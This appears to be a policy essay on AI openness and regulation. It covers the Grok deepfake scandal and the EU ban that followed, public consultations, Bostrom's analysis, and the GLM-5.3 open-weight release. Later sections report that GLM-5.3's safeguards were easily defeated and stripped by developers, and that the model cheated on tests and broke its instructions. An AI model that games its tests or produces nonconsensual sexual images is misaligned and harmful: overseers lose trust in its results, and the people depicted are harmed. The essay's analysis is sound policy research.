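The debate over Claude Mythos Preview was often well informed, but it led to few binding rules. Executive Order 14409, which may have been a response to it, asks companies only for voluntary cooperation. A scandal earlier in 2026 seems to have had a stronger effect. Users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made vast numbers of sexualised pictures of real people, and about half a year later the European Union banned AI systems that produce intimate pictures without consent. The Grok case is a good test of the last two steps in the argument for openness, that outsiders' findings reach the public and that policy then responds.

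### The pictures and the counts

Grok has an account on X, the social network that Musk also owns. Anyone could reply to a photograph on X and tell Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the result publicly. In late December 2025 xAI added an image-editing feature, and within days users were using it to undress women and girls in images, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026). In the sample behind *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by the European non-profit AI Forensics, 95% of the messages to Grok were replies to other people's posts. Users could make plain requests without having to trick any safeguard.

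Four outside counts appeared in January, the first from AI Forensics. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported another, by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh. The New York Times (2026) and the Center for Countering Digital Hate each estimated a total.

| Who counted | What they examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 20,000 pictures from 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
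| Genevieve Oh | Pictures Grok posted on X in 24 hours | About 6,700 an hour were sexually suggestive or "nudifying" |
| The New York Times | 525,000 pictures from 1 to 7 January | At least 41% sexualised women, or 1.8 million over nine days |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 of the 4.6 million pictures from 11 days | 65% sexualised someone, or about 3 million |

The two totals differ partly because the newspaper counted only pictures of women and meant its estimate to be conservative, while the centre included men and children. Both used AI models to classify the pictures. The centre's sample, described in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, was large enough to make sampling error in the 65% figure trivial. Its estimate for children, given as 23,000 in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*,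 is less precise because it corresponds to only about 100 pictures in the sample. Sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000, and errors in the model's age estimates add to the uncertainty.

The people who counted Grok's images did not need its weights or xAI's permission, because its output was public. *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days* reported that Grok's app and website still let users make sexual pictures in private after X had restricted the public account. AI Forensics examined about 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, but that sample cannot show how common requests for such content were among all private conversations.

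### From the pictures to the ban

Officials acted before most of the figures were published. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, after two members of parliament raised the matter, and AI Forensics (2026) published its first count three days later. On 8 January the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents on Grok. On 12 January the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. The two large totals came out on 22 January, after X had limited the tool to paying users and announced measures against intimate pictures of real people.

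The totals therefore cannot have started the investigations. Users, victims and journalists could see the pictures, which was enough to prompt the investigations. The counts did show that the abuse went beyond a few cases, and they let outsiders check the company's fixes. AI Forensics found that the share of pictures showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by mid-January, but that Grok could still produce sexualised pictures on 20 January.

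The EU already had a suitable law in progress, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission had proposed in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act and postpone parts of it. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the proposal did not include a ban on sexual deepfakes (realistic AI-made sexual images of real people). Eunews reported that the European Parliament announced in mid-January that it would push for one.

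EU governments and negotiators in Parliament took two months to agree to ban AI nudification apps. Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps* described lawmakers as still divided despite the outrage over Grok. In February Spain proposed a ban to the other governments, whose replies appear in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026). Belgium, Ireland and Slovenia supported the aim, while Finland objected that new prohibitions could delay the whole package. France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia then threatened to block the package unless it contained a ban. The governments added one to their joint position on 10 March, and negotiators in Parliament agreed to one the next day. The Next Web attributes the momentum to a letter in which the Commission admitted that existing law did not ban such systems, but by The Next Web's own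 dates the governments acted a day before the Commission confirmed this.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) followed on 8 July, and companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

Most of the documented link between Grok and the ban comes from journalists. The Next Web calls the ban "direct fallout from the Grok scandal". The Star's *EU moves to ban AI that creates nonconsensual sexual images* (2026) reports that a committee vote in March followed the outcry, and heise online's *EU Parliament wants to ban Nudifier apps* says the ban directly targets providers like Grok. Official texts are less explicit. The press release on the final vote, the European Parliament's *AI Act*, does not mention Grok, and neither do the general comments that open the governments' replies. In the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*,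 Michael McNamara, who helped steer the package through Parliament, said only that citizens expected such a ban.

The Grok scandal probably explains the timing of the ban better than the fact that there was one. The Commission proposed no ban in November, and Parliament wanted one within weeks of the scandal, which is hard to explain without Grok. But the Commission was already reviewing which practices the AI Act should prohibit, so a ban might have come later anyway.

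This finding was also unusually easy to turn into law. People needed no training to understand the pictures. AI Forensics counted more than 350 public figures among those depicted, about a third of them politicians, so some legislators could see colleagues among the victims. The governments that threatened to hold up the package also had a strong bargaining position, because it had to pass before August to stop the obligations it postponed from taking effect.

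The law covers less than the researchers counted. According to Parliament's summary, it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activities without consent, unless the provider has adequate safeguards. AI Forensics had counted people in minimal attire, and warned that narrow definitions miss pictures that put a woman in a bikini or remove a Muslim woman's hijab. A bikini picture may fall outside the ban, depending on how courts read "intimate parts". Legislators took up the problem but chose a different remedy from AI Forensics, which had wanted officials to investigate X and xAI under existing rules and governments to widen their criminal laws.

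The same law postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The final vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, was on the whole package, so it is a poor measure of support for the ban. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the European digital rights network EDRi, criticises legislators for rushing the ban and bypassing the AI Act's procedure for adding prohibitions.

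Publicity seems to have changed Grok before the law did. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that researchers thought the filters xAI had introduced since January had reduced the undressing of real people, though Grok still produced explicit videos of what appeared to be synthetic women.

### What reaches newspaper readers

Even in this successful case, the findings changed as others repeated them. Bloomberg reported that Oh had counted about 6,700 pictures an hour. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* gave the same number for 24 hours. The Next Web also gave 6,700 for the period of 5 to 6 January, but credited it to AI Forensics. Bloomberg's version is the most plausible because it implies about 160,000 pictures a day, not far from The New York Times' estimate of 200,000. A rate of 6,700 a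 day would be about a thirtieth of the Times' estimate.

Other accounts also misdescribed the centre's total. The centre estimated that there were 3 million sexualised pictures, but cautioned that it did not examine the original photographs or determine consent, according to the news aggregator Particle's *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-written summary in a database of incidents, called all 3 million "non-consensual". Eunews called them "sexually explicit", although the centre's examples included a girl in a bikini. These mistakes probably did little harm here, because every version was alarming. They would matter more if legislators had to decide whether a harm was common enough to regulate.

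More technical subjects fare worse. In *One of Silicon Valley's Most Divisive Topics*, Paris, Guo and Moon studied how newspapers cover openness in AI. They searched four American newspapers, France's *Le Monde* and China's state-owned *China Daily* for articles from January 2020 to March 2025, and selected 223 that dealt with the subject in at least one sentence. One of the three researchers read every article in full and grouped the passages by theme.

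Most journalists did not distinguish between levels of access. Of the 156 articles in English, 146 used the term "open source" and only four used "open weights". Of the 92 definitions of openness found, 35 referred to source code, six to weights and four to data. One article in *USA Today* called the DeepSeek app "completely open-source", although the company had published the model's weights but kept the app proprietary. Readers could easily conclude that outsiders can inspect the training data of an "open source" model, which is seldom true.

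Fairly few articles argued that openness supports public oversight. About 66% mentioned some benefit to society, most often innovation, but only 31 articles (14%) mentioned inspection or accountability, and 28 mentioned safety. Risks to society appeared in 32%. Company news and model releases were the main subject of 94 articles, while 43 were mainly about governance and ethics. More than a third of the articles appeared after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so the news cycle largely determined when readers heard about openness.

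Paris and colleagues also criticise newspapers for presenting a choice between fully open and fully closed models. They attribute this partly to journalists' sources, few of whom expressed nuanced views. Meta was overrepresented in the American newspapers and Mistral in the French one, and both companies had models to promote. Newspapers labelled many claims as opinions, including 87% of the statements that openness improves safety. This caution was appropriate, but the labels do not help readers decide which claims are right.

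The study is limited evidence about informed debate. *China Daily* is not independent, and one reader's judgements shaped the themes. The researchers examined what newspapers printed, not what readers learned. They also studied coverage of the argument over openness, and reporters may explain a concrete finding, such as a model giving a teenager a dangerous answer, much more accurately.

### Consultations that few people answered

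Surveys show strong public support for regulating AI, but they do not show which rules legislators should write. Governments ask for more specific advice through public consultations. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares three of these consultations.

| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Models with open weights | A national roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI | Safe and responsible AI |
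| Time to respond | Five weeks in 2024 | Nine days in 2024 | Two months in 2023 |
| Responses | 326 | 73 | 510 |
| Largest group | Individuals (74%) | Academics (58%) | Individuals (36% of published responses) |
| What the government reported afterwards | That it had listened, without saying what changed | That comments had improved the roadmap | Which concerns it had heard and what it would do about them |

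The consultations drew about one response for every 50,000 people in Australia, one for every 700,000 in Colombia and one for every million in the United States. The American consultation, in which Mozilla and its allies called for caution about regulating open models, posed nine main questions with 52 sub-questions. Officials publicised it mainly through a legal notice and speeches at Washington think tanks. Colombia published its draft two days before the consultation opened and did not attach it to the announcement, and one respondent had trouble finding it.

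These numbers exaggerate the problem in one respect. A single letter can represent many organisations, as Mozilla's did, and a government can learn everything it needs from 50 well-argued submissions. But the people who know about such consultations are mostly insiders who already have other ways to reach officials. Colombia's organisers classified only one response as coming from an individual.

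Aaronson and Moreno rated none of the three governments as responsive. The evidence is strongest against Colombia, which published its final roadmap six days after the consultation closed and left the structure and content of the draft largely intact. The ministry told the researchers that its staff had analysed the comments carefully and incorporated relevant ones. The US government's July 2024 report advised against restricting open weights for the time being, which was close to what Mozilla wanted, but it did not show whether the comments had influenced that advice.

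The verdict on Australia seems too harsh. Its government published a response that linked specific submissions to measures, and it set up a temporary expert group, as many respondents had requested. It had also held roundtables and an online meeting with 345 participants. Timing may have helped, because the consultation overlapped with an inquiry into Robodebt, a scheme in which officials had used automated calculations to demand unlawful repayments from welfare recipients. Australians learned from the inquiry how badly governed software could harm people, though they could not examine the system themselves.

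Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD finding that only 32% of people in member countries think their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a consultation. If people expect officials to ignore them, staying silent is reasonable, and better information about AI will not change that.

### Forums that brief citizens first

Few people know enough to respond to consultations, a problem that deliberative forums address. Organisers typically choose participants partly at random, brief them and let them discuss the subject before asking for their opinions.

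In March 2024 Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs held an online forum on fraudulent advertisements, many of which used AI-made likenesses of famous people. It texted 200,000 random telephone numbers and chose about 450 volunteers who resembled the population. They discussed remedies in small groups. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister and a signatory of Mozilla's Joint Statement, has said that more than 85% supported the resulting package. In July Taiwan passed a law that requires advertising platforms to disclose who pays for an advertisement and can make them liable for victims' losses.

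The participants could judge the harm from the advertisements themselves, without using the models behind them. The forum's influence is less certain than the order of events suggests, because much of the account comes from Tang, whose ministry organised it, and the government was already working on measures against fraud. Everyday experience would be much less useful in a forum about which tests a developer must run before releasing a model.

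In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke et al., 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago tested a forum that includes AI models. They asked 746 people to help divide a budget among four priorities in AI safety. On privacy, for example, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data. Each participant tried three methods: debating with four AI agents that played other people, being interviewed by an agent that then argued on their behalf, and being interviewed by a single AI model that wrote the policy alone.

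Participants' views changed significantly under every method, and more when they took part in the debate themselves than when an agent spoke for them. They preferred taking part to having an agent, and having an agent to leaving the decision to a single model. The changes in their views do not show that they became better informed, especially since they debated only with machines.

In almost 6,000 simulated debates, Anthis and colleagues found that agents instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative had more influence. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude had the most influence, and those based on a Mistral model had the least. If agents debated on citizens' behalf, a citizen's influence would therefore depend partly on which company's model represented them.

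One proposal is to let AI agents take part in decisions that rely on information companies and governments cannot readily share. Citizens would then be represented by an agent with access to the confidential information. But they would have to trust its judgement without seeing the evidence, much as they now have to trust embedded evaluators, and the agent might run on a model from a company under discussion.

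In 2023 OpenAI's "Democratic Inputs to AI" programme gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways for the public to influence how AI models behave. Most built variations on one method, in which participants write statements and vote on each other's, and software identifies the points of agreement. For *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?* (2024), Moats and Ganguly read the teams' reports, contacted all ten teams and heard from about half.

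They praised the teams' ingenuity but found that most shared six assumptions: that participation must work on a large scale, concern a single general model, follow a single procedure, produce abstract principles, reach consensus and involve a representative public. OpenAI's call had encouraged this by asking for online methods that could handle at least 500 people. One team instead worked with African artists on an image generator that would credit and pay the artists whose work it drew on. That project raised a question about who owns training data, which would never come up in a vote on how a chatbot should answer questions about abortion.

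The choice of procedure also affects who takes part. OpenAI acknowledged that people who were anxious about AI might be less willing to join, which is a serious bias in an exercise about AI. Moats and Ganguly cite public hearings on nuclear power in 1970s Britain, which required certain kinds of evidence and so sidelined activists with economic objections. They accept that OpenAI's exercise was a pilot by a company that has to make a profit, and conclude that participation need not, and perhaps should not, happen through AI companies alone.

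In 2025 OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people on the document that describes how its models should behave, and changed some passages in response. But the participants were advising a company about its product, and the company decided which advice to take. Legislators can also ignore a public forum's advice, but voters can remove them from office.

### Seeing a system without power over it

The media scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford challenged the assumption behind many of these efforts in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), arguing that seeing how a system works does not necessarily give people power over it. Exposure achieves little if those exposed face no consequences, and repeated exposure of this kind can make the public cynical. A company can also publish so much that the important parts are hard to find. Transparency relies on individuals to find, understand and act on the information,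 but most lack the time and influence to do so. Even experts who can read a system's code may not understand its behaviour, and by the time they do, the system may have changed.

X's disclosures before the scandal support this objection. European law requires the largest platforms to publish assessments of the risks they create. According to AI Forensics, X's assessment described generative AI as a significant source of risk for illegal content but did not name Grok. xAI had also signed a voluntary code that covers the risk of child sexual abuse material and intimate pictures made without consent. In December 2025, the Commission had fined X €120 million for failures of transparency in advertising. Grok still made the pictures, despite the disclosed risk and the recent fine.

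Once the pictures were public, governments used powers they already had, including the power to block Grok and to investigate X under a law that allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide revenue. X restricted the tool within two weeks. Publicity worked because people with power over X were paying attention, but they could not have acted on pictures they did not know about. Ananny and Crawford showed that transparency is not enough on its own, but it can still be necessary.

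Information can also create power. When the Commission admitted that existing law did not ban such systems, members of Parliament gained a strong argument for a new prohibition. But information gives less power to people without such allies. The 241 individuals who answered the American consultation had a detailed government briefing on open models but no way to make officials respond.

Ananny and Crawford wanted people to examine the whole arrangement of companies, users, rules and machines and ask who in it could be held responsible. They did not recommend secrecy. Their approach fits the Grok case well, because the public would have learned little from the model's weights about why X let strangers alter each other's photographs or who decided to offer that feature to paying customers.

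### Waiting for evidence that companies control

Another objection is that demanding better information can itself delay regulation. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that a very high standard of evidence leads legislators to systematically neglect some risks. They attribute this partly to companies' control over which outsiders may study their models and which internal results are published. Harms that are familiar and simple to measure are also easier to document than harms that are diffuse or unprecedented. The paper cites the tobacco industry in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s, whose defenders called for more evidence to postpone action.

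Requiring strong evidence of a risk can delay a worthwhile rule. Suppose a rule would cost $10 million a year and would prevent $200 million of harm a year if a suspected risk is real. The rule is worth having once the chance that the risk is real exceeds 5%. A legislature that waits until it is 90% sure would leave people unprotected at every probability between 5% and 90%. If a company that the rule would regulate holds the evidence that could raise the probability from 20% to 90%, it has a reason to keep that evidence private, because disclosure could lead to the rule.

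People who favour a high standard of evidence have reasonable replies. Mozilla's signatories feared that governments would rush into the wrong kind of regulation, and a bad law can be hard to repeal. The figures in such a calculation are usually guesses, and someone who exaggerates the harm can justify almost any rule. The argument that the decisive evidence is hidden can be misused in the same way, because nobody can refute it without that evidence. EDRi's complaint about the European ban shows that legislators can act too hastily even when the evidence is plentiful and public.

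Companies also do not control all the evidence. X could not stop outsiders from counting pictures that Grok had already posted, but they could count them only because X had chosen to make Grok's answers public. If people had made the same pictures in a private app, legislators who insisted on reliable totals would have had to ask xAI for them.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, such as requiring developers to register, document their models and report incidents, and protecting whistleblowers. They list 15 goals of this kind. Recent disclosure laws adopt some of them, although many of the resulting reports go only to officials. Such rules are a sensible first step when the facts are uncertain, because they cost less than a ban and are easier to reverse, but they offer much less protection against a single sudden catastrophe.

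## The risks of openness and who decides what stays closed

Published weights let researchers measure what a model has memorised, but they also let criminals remove its safeguards and let rival developers build on it. Whether what researchers learn is worth these risks depends on what a developer releases and when. Who decides also matters, because the people a release could harm rarely have a say.

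### Bostrom's analysis of openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how more openness would affect two long-term problems: the control problem of building AI systems that do what their designers intend, and the political problem of ensuring that the people empowered by advanced AI use it for the common good. His answer depended on what a developer opens.

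| What the developer opens | Bostrom's judgement | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Source code and scientific ideas | Good in the near term, risky when very advanced AI is close | Cheaper and wider use, but a tighter race between developers |
| Data | Much the same as code and science | Some datasets contain private information, and many suit only one application |
| Safety techniques | "Unambiguously good" if they reveal little else | Every developer can use them, and outsiders can improve them |
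| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed | Society can prepare, but rivals may hurry |
| Values, goals and governance | Generally welcome | Rivals who trust a project have less reason to cut corners |

The race argument applies mainly to open code and open science. If all developers have the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so more of them stay close to the leader. Suppose making a very advanced system safe takes six months after it is otherwise finished. A developer with a year's lead can do the safety work and still come first. One with a three-month lead would have to let a rival overtake it, and might skip the work instead. Safeguards that make a system slower or weaker create the same temptation. A larger group of leading developers is also more likely to include a reckless one.

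Close competition also has the benefit of making it harder for a small group to monopolise advanced AI. Bostrom still thought the overall political effect was probably negative for anyone mainly trying to avoid a catastrophe that ends humanity's future. He called his conclusions tentative, and they rest on reasoning about a technology that did not exist.

The race argument is weaker while very advanced AI is far off, because rivals would learn today's ideas anyway before the final stage of the race. A developer could therefore be open at first and closed later. But then nobody could treat its early openness as a promise to share the benefits, which was a main reason for wanting openness. Bostrom described openness as part of OpenAI's brand, and OpenAI now keeps its most capable models closed.

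Bostrom did not separately discuss publishing trained weights. Publishing weights helps a rival catch up more than publishing code does, because a rival with only the code still has to pay for training. The developers that publish weights are usually behind the leaders, so publication mostly helps other trailing developers catch up.

Bostrom's analysis supports transparency more than public access. Citizens debating regulation mostly need to know what models can do, how developers keep them safe and what the developers want, and he had serious doubts only about openness on the first. He thought developers can more easily deceive themselves about a system's safety than about its abilities, because they get less objective feedback on safety. He therefore favoured partial openness that lets outsiders help with safety work and supervise a project's plans, which is close to what embedded evaluators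 are now trying to do.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

A developer that hosts a model handles every request. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, write that after release this lets the developer watch for abuse, limit use, close accounts, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. The developer has none of these controls over a downloaded copy, which is a file on someone else's computer. Existing copies still work even if the developer deletes the original from the website that distributed it.

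Publishing a corrected version does not solve the problem, because nobody can make users install it, and people who exploit a flaw have good reason to keep the old version (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*). Safety tests also lose much of their value, because users can alter the model after the developer has tested it. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200.

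A developer can publish a closed model later but cannot take back one it has already published. Elizabeth Seger, the lead author of the 2023 paper, therefore argued in an interview with the Carnegie Council against treating the choice as permanent, since a developer could keep a model closed while people study its effects and then decide whether to publish it. She also noted that someone who wants to misuse a model mostly needs its weights, while someone who wants to understand it often needs the training code and a record of how the developer built it. So a company that publishes only the weights takes on most of the risk and provides only part of the benefit.

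Releasing a model's weights cannot be undone, which is a reason to wait, but waiting has drawbacks. Researchers and defenders go without the model, thieves may steal the weights anyway, and a temporary restriction can become permanent if nobody has a duty to review it.

### The marginal-risk test

In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a six-step test for judging such risks in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They argued that critics should measure marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing tools already allow. A model that explains how to write a phishing email adds little risk if criminals already write good ones.

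1. Identify who would misuse the model, and how.
2. Establish how serious the threat already is without open models.
3. Establish how well existing defences work against it.
4. Gather evidence of what open models add.
5. Judge how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to existing studies of misuse, on subjects from disinformation to biological weapons, and found that most had skipped some steps. They concluded that the research was too limited to establish how much risk open models added. They judged the added risk low for automated discovery of software flaws, but considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent.

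The test is a useful discipline, because any powerful tool looks alarming when examined alone. It also has several weaknesses.

The starting point moves with each release, because each public model becomes one of the existing tools against which people judge the next. If each of ten releases raised the danger by 10%, every one might look acceptable, but together they would multiply the danger by about 2.6 (1.1^10). Comparing each release with the tools available on a fixed date would avoid this, though people would have to agree on the date.

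A developer may also excuse a release by saying that someone else will publish a similar model within months, so its own release only brings the danger forward. That can be true, but every company could make the same argument. Even a delay of months matters, because defenders use the time to repair software. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that open models lagged closed ones by six to ten months for most of 2025, and that the gap has since shrunk. The institute warned that this leaves defenders less time, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

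Evidence that a model adds risk is hardest to get when it matters most. Researchers can compare how well beginners perform a task with and without a model, but such trials are slow, and for the worst weapons they can test only harmless substitutes. Kapoor and colleagues asked critics for evidence but did not settle what should happen until it exists. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argued that a high standard of evidence can delay worthwhile rules. However, requiring developers to prove a model safe before releasing it might keep useful models closed for no good reason.

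### What GLM-5.3's open weights allowed

In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu AI, announced an open-weight model called GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company warned that it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. During that time Z.ai strengthened the safeguards and gave access only to chosen security partners. The reporters Baptista and Chen described Z.ai's argument that developers of free software and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too. This is a reasonable complaint about Claude Mythos Preview, which even Stenberg could not use directly to check curl.

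In September the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model to date at cyber tasks, and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American models. Twelve days later Anthropic published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which reported that the model, like Mythos Preview, could build complete attacks on software by itself. In Anthropic's simulations, simple techniques defeated the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

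Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts in one browser test and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. Within days of the launch, several developers had published versions with weakened safeguards, which Z.ai could not withdraw. Weakening the safeguards this way cut the model's refusal rate from above 90% to about 2% or 3% on two of Anthropic's three sets of harmful requests.

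The release did seem to give criminals more capability than the models they could already download. In another of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of the tasks and Mythos Preview on 6%, while two other popular open-weight models succeeded on none, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. The 2024 judgement that open models added little risk in finding software flaws therefore needs revising. However, Anthropic's own researchers ran the experiments, so the results do not show how much the model would help someone without training. The public debate about Mythos Preview had also lacked a measure of this.

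Z.ai could not stop Anthropic from running these tests or publishing the results, because anyone could download the weights. Anthropic was also a competitor whose business depends on closed models. Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic was considering going public and had released two new models soon after its chief executive called for a slower pace. It found the results less surprising than Anthropic implied, since altered versions of open models are common. It also said that running GLM-5.3 at a useful speed takes enormous computing power. That requirement would deter an amateur more than a well-funded gang.

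A competitor is a useful critic because it has skilled staff and a strong motive to look for faults, though its choice of what to test is less trustworthy. Anthropic reported that the same attacks failed against its own safeguarded Claude models, but one of the methods required access to the weights, which outsiders do not have for Claude. The comparison fairly shows that a criminal would find GLM-5.3 easier to misuse. However, outsiders cannot check the results for Claude as thoroughly as those for GLM-5.3.

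CAISI had reached broadly similar conclusions about GLM-5.3's abilities before Anthropic published its findings. In October, the security company Irregular reported that the model had carried out multi-stage attacks and, in separate tests, had broken its instructions, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). Readers could therefore compare three sets of tests within about two months of the release. For Mythos Preview in April, by contrast, the UK institute provided nearly all the independent evidence about complete attacks. Openness made it easier to establish how dangerous GLM-5.3 was, but it also gave criminals access to the model's dangerous abilities.

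### Positions on open weights in 2026

The dispute began before GLM-5.3 appeared. In late July, shortly after reports that the Trump administration was again considering a ban on Chinese models, a group of companies led by Microsoft published an open letter in favour of open weights. The letter had 25 signatories at first, according to Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counts 235 by 2 August and interprets the letter as an attempt to stop the government from restricting open models on safety grounds.

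Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open weights spread the benefits of AI, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. The signatories concede that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar ability. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

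The argument that openness helps defenders is strongest when they can act on what a model finds. Anthropic reported in May that repairing flaws took longer than finding them, and a model that helps both attackers and defenders find flaws faster does not remove that delay. The argument that closed systems can hide failures is sound. ChatGPT's undisclosed delay in alerting parents is a small example, though publishing the model's weights would not have revealed it.

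The signatories have different interests. Nvidia sells the chips on which open models run, and many of the others build products on models they did not train. OpenAI and Google keep their most capable models closed, but the letter they signed did not commit anyone to publishing a model. In August, less than a month after the letter, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman publicly warned about open-weight models with cyber skills close to the best available, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. His warning is consistent with the letter if OpenAI supports open weights in general but not for models with the most dangerous abilities.

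Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) similarly argues that open models are not inherently less secure and that rules penalising them would give other countries the lead in open models. GLM-5.3 lends this concern some support, since an American ban on publishing weights would not have stopped a Chinese company from releasing it and would have left American researchers with fewer domestic models to study.

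Foundation Capital reported that Anthropic was the only major AI company that had not signed the letter. Anthropic published its own statement three days after the letter. After testing GLM-5.3, it asked governments to run independent safety tests of sufficiently capable models, including GLM-5.3's successors, and asked developers to put safeguards around models with advanced cyber abilities. These demands were narrower than a ban on open weights, and a small open-weight model for translation or teaching would presumably escape both. But no known safeguard reliably survives once people can alter the weights, so for the most capable models the second demand may amount to a ban, which would leave Anthropic competing with fewer free alternatives.

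Toh and Jain propose graduated access, in which the conditions for using a model become stricter as it becomes more dangerous.

| Tier | Intended users | Conditions | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for learning | Students, teachers and the general public | Anonymous use is acceptable | Open |
| AI for exploration | Researchers, developers and businesses | Registration and identity checks that tighten with capability | Open for less capable models, restricted for others |
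| Full-scale frontier AI | Approved organisations with a legitimate need | Recorded use, and access that the provider can withdraw | Closed |

A model's capability, autonomy, field of use and declared purpose each indicate a tier, and the model goes into the highest one. Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, rather than developers to set the tiers. This would keep open models available for most purposes and take the decision away from companies that profit from it. However, the public would learn about AI from deliberately limited models, while the disputes over regulation mostly concern the top tier. Auditors would still have access to that tier, so the public would depend on their freedom to publish what they find. The system would also need wide international agreement, because one country that allowed the publication of restricted models could supply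 everyone else.

### Whether releasing a model is democratic

Companies often say they are "democratising AI" when they publish a model. In *Democratising AI* (2023), Seger, Aviv Ovadya and colleagues distinguished four meanings of the phrase and argued that giving people access to a model should not be equated with all four.

| What people democratise | What this means | What publishing a model's weights does |
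|---|---|---|
| Use | More people can benefit from AI | Lets people run the model privately, if they have suitable computers or can rent them |
| Development | More people can help to design and build AI | Lets people adapt the model, but not influence how the developer trained it |
| Profits | Society shares the money that AI earns | Lets others earn money from the model, though much of it may go to owners of computing power |
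| Governance | More people can influence decisions about AI | Gives them no say in whether or how the company releases the model |

GLM-5.3 did well on use and fairly well on development. A small security team could run it without asking permission, which it could not do with Mythos Preview. But Z.ai alone decided to publish GLM-5.3, just as Anthropic alone decided to restrict Mythos Preview. A hospital with an unrepaired software flaw had no influence over either decision, although both affected its safety.

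Defenders of open models can answer that who controls a technology matters more than who decides when to release it. After publication, no single company can raise the price, censor the answers or cut off a country, so power is more widely spread than before. Seger, now at the Tony Blair Institute, called preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, as reported in *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026). Democracies also usually pass general laws and let authors and companies decide what to publish within them, rather than voting on each publication.

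That answer is convincing for most models, because their misuse does limited harm and the law can deal with it afterwards. It is weaker for a model that could cause severe harm to people who never used it. Publication gives every user power over the model, including users who want to attack others, while potential victims gain only the power they can get by using it for defence. It also takes away the choice to restrict the model later, because a legislature can't recall thousands of copies.

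The risk grows with the number of developers, because it takes only one to publish a harmful model. Suppose ten developers each have a model that would do more harm than good if published, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one publishes is about 65% (1 − 0.9^10), even if all ten are honest and careful. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in 2016. A regulator with a veto could wrongly keep a useful model closed, but it could reverse that decision later.

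### Thompson on democratic secrecy

If legislators or regulators keep some models closed, they must explain why, and a full explanation might be dangerous. The political theorist Dennis Thompson examined this problem for governments in "Democratic Secrecy" (1999). Citizens cannot hold officials to account for policies they know nothing about, but some policies that citizens want would fail if officials carried them out in public, as a police raid would if its date were announced.

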